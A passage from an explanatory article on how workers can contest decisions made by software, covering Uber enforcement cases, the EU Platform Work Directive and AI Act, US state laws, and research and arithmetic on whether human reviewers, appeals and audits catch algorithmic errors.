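Enforcing these rights takes years. Later in 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the required information, as Personnel Today reported. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French authority that cooperated on the case, traces the case to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber said it would appeal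 and that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A large fine may change how a platform treats its drivers, but suspended drivers who have rent to pay need an answer much sooner.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets deadlines in days and weeks. The table lists its main rules alongside what the courier needs. The rules come from the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

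| Need | What platforms must do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Describe their automated systems in writing by a worker's first day, including the main factors and their relative importance |
| Reasons | Explain any decision that software makes or supports, and give written reasons for a suspension, termination or refusal to pay by the day it takes effect |
| A reviewer with authority | Have a person make every decision to suspend or terminate, and employ overseers with the training and authority to override the software |
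| Time | Provide "sufficient" staff for oversight, and answer a request for review in writing within two weeks |
| Protection | Refrain from punishing workers who complain or overseers who do their job |
| Correcting the system | If a decision infringed a worker's rights, correct it or pay compensation, and take steps to prevent a repeat, such as changing the software or dropping it |

These rules cover more decisions than Article 22 because most of them also apply when software only supports the decision. A platform can't avoid explaining a suspension by having a person approve it. If a worker shows facts that suggest a dismissal was retaliation, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason.

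The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another and forbids them from monitoring it. Couriers could use such a channel to discover that one restaurant is the source of many of their suspensions. The sub-postmasters who called the Horizon helpline had no such channel, and staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem.

The duty to correct the system applies only when someone's rights have been infringed. Software that keeps sending couriers to a closed restaurant wastes money but may infringe nobody's rights, so the platform could ignore the problem. The deadlines are also mismatched. A platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it. A courier who requests a review ten days after a decision could get a timely reply on day 24, ten days after the correction deadline.

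The directive doesn't help the restaurant's cook, because it covers only digital labor platforms, not ordinary employers that buy a scheduling app.

Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver, reported in Hungarian in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. Eurofound (2026), an EU research agency, recorded that Germany had not published a draft as of late September. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws.

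A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a courier in Berlin can't yet hold a platform to the directive's two-week limit. The courier can still use the GDPR.

### High-risk systems in Europe and state law in America

The EU's AI Act also applies to ordinary employers. It classifies software as high-risk if it is used to hire people, decide on promotion or dismissal, evaluate workers, or assign tasks based on their behavior or personal traits. A scheduler that uses only availability might therefore avoid the strictest rules, but one that gives the best shifts to the fastest cooks probably would not. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk systems must respond to a human operator, and their overseers must have the necessary competence.

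These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July, postponed them, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the legislature's reasons. For employment systems, the new date is December 2, 2027. (High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.)

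Even then, the oversight duties won't give workers an appeal, because they require someone to watch the system but not to hear from the cook. Article 86 of the Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. As the legal blog post *Right to explanation* points out, the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. An explanation can help someone write an objection, but Article 86 doesn't require anyone to read the objection.

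American workers have no general federal right to appeal a decision made by software, and state laws vary. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and discharge. The law also bans discriminatory uses of AI but doesn't create a right to human review.

In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools.

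Separate rules from California's privacy agency, approved in September 2025, gave larger businesses until January 1, 2027, to comply. When software makes significant employment decisions without real human involvement, the business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But the rules exempt software that only assigns work or sets pay, as long as it works as intended and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. The cook's schedule would probably be exempt.

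### Whether reviewers catch errors

Laws that require human review depend on reviewers noticing mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required of them. He also argued that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed software, since an agency can point to its reviewer instead of fixing the fault. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

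A 2025 hiring experiment shows how far people may defer to AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants also favored it, up to 90 percent of the time. They were recruited online and had no stake in the job, so professional recruiters might resist more. Still, a person made every final choice, so these decisions would have satisfied a policy that required only that a human decide.

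Reviewers may also stop noticing that they need more information, and so may not call the restaurant. In the 2026 experiment on admitting uncertainty, people with AI advice almost never declined to give a judgment.

A second AI doesn't provide an independent review if it sees the first decision. In the 2025 trial with 70 doctors, the AI's list of diagnoses was meant to be independent, but it often repeated those the AI had already seen. A company that automates its appeals could hide the original decision from the second system until that system has reached its own. The people who reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a worker were even less independent, since their own lab had prompted it.

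None of these experiments included an appeal, so participants saw an AI's answer without anyone telling them what was wrong with it. A courier who writes "check when the restaurant handed over the food" gives the reviewer a specific place to look, which should make errors easier to find. But the reviewer may discount the message because every late courier has a motive to blame the restaurant. Researchers could test whether objections help by giving reviewers the same wrong decisions with and without the worker's objection.

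### When overrides make decisions worse

Changing more decisions doesn't necessarily make someone a better reviewer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked.

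Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar pattern among employers in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018). At 15 firms that used a job test to rank applicants for low-skilled service work, managers who more often overruled the ranking hired employees who left sooner. The managers may have cared about qualities other than staying in the job. In the 2025 medical trial, the AI alone also scored higher than doctors working with it.

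A reviewer who corrects most of the software's errors can still do more harm than good, because the software usually gets far more decisions right than wrong, and the reviewer may overturn some of the right ones. Suppose the software gets 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60 percent of the wrong decisions they see but also overturns 10 percent of the right ones. The table compares reviewing all 1,000 decisions with reviewing 100 appeals, half of them justified.

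| | Review all 1,000 decisions | Review 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 48 | 30 |
| Right decisions overturned | 92 | 5 |
| Errors remaining | 124 | 55 |

Reviewing every decision raises the number of errors from 80 to 124, while having the same reviewer hear only appeals lowers it to 55. At these rates, review helps only if more than one in seven of the reviewed decisions is wrong. Appeals can raise the share of wrong decisions among those reviewed, because the people affected often have information the software lacks. A company with mediocre reviewers may therefore do better with an easy appeal process than with a person who signs off on everything. That advantage disappears if people with good grounds to appeal don't use the process.

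### Few appeals and many errors

Suppose a platform's software makes 1,000 decisions about couriers in a month. Two couriers appeal and one wins. The company then audits 100 of the decisions, chosen at random, and finds 8 wrong. That implies about 80 errors in the month, of which appeals corrected one. A manager who sees only the appeal figures may conclude that the software is wrong once in a thousand decisions.

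The estimate is rough, since 8 errors in a sample of 100 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3.5 to 15 percent, or roughly 35 to 150 errors in the month. Even at the low end, appeals caught about one error in 35. The share of appeals that succeed, which here is half, doesn't improve the estimate, because the couriers who appeal aren't a random sample of those the software judged.

The other couriers may not have known there was a decision to appeal, or may have kept quiet for any of the reasons workers gave in interviews. Some errors are also too small to be worth appealing. Few drivers would spend half an hour contesting a fare that was 80 cents too low, even if the same error occurred on every trip. The Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International is trying to address such decisions through a collective action. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an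 extract from its summons against Uber, challenges the way automated decisions allocate rides and determine what drivers earn.

Other errors favor the worker, such as a bonus paid by mistake, and workers don't appeal those. The employee who kept arriving late would never have appealed Luna's leniency. A random audit can find errors that help workers as well as errors that hurt them.

An audit has its own weaknesses. Auditors who see the software's decision may defer to it, so they should judge the facts before they see what it decided. They can also find errors that aren't there. If they catch every real error but wrongly condemn 5 percent of the correct decisions, 8 findings would point to only about 3 real errors in 100. Having someone else check the 8 cases costs little and would expose much of this problem. (An audit of past decisions also answers a different question from planting errors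 in drafts, which tests whether staff speak up.)

The 8 errors can also show the company what to fix. If 6 of them blamed couriers for time spent waiting at restaurants, the company should change the rule that caused this, search the other 900 decisions for the same fault, and restore the pay or ratings of affected couriers, including those who never complained. It should then check that the change worked. A second audit of 100 decisions might find only 2 errors, but a difference that large would arise about one time in ten even if the change had done nothing. Running the old cases through the new rule would be a quicker test, and would also show whether the rule now excuses couriers who really were late.
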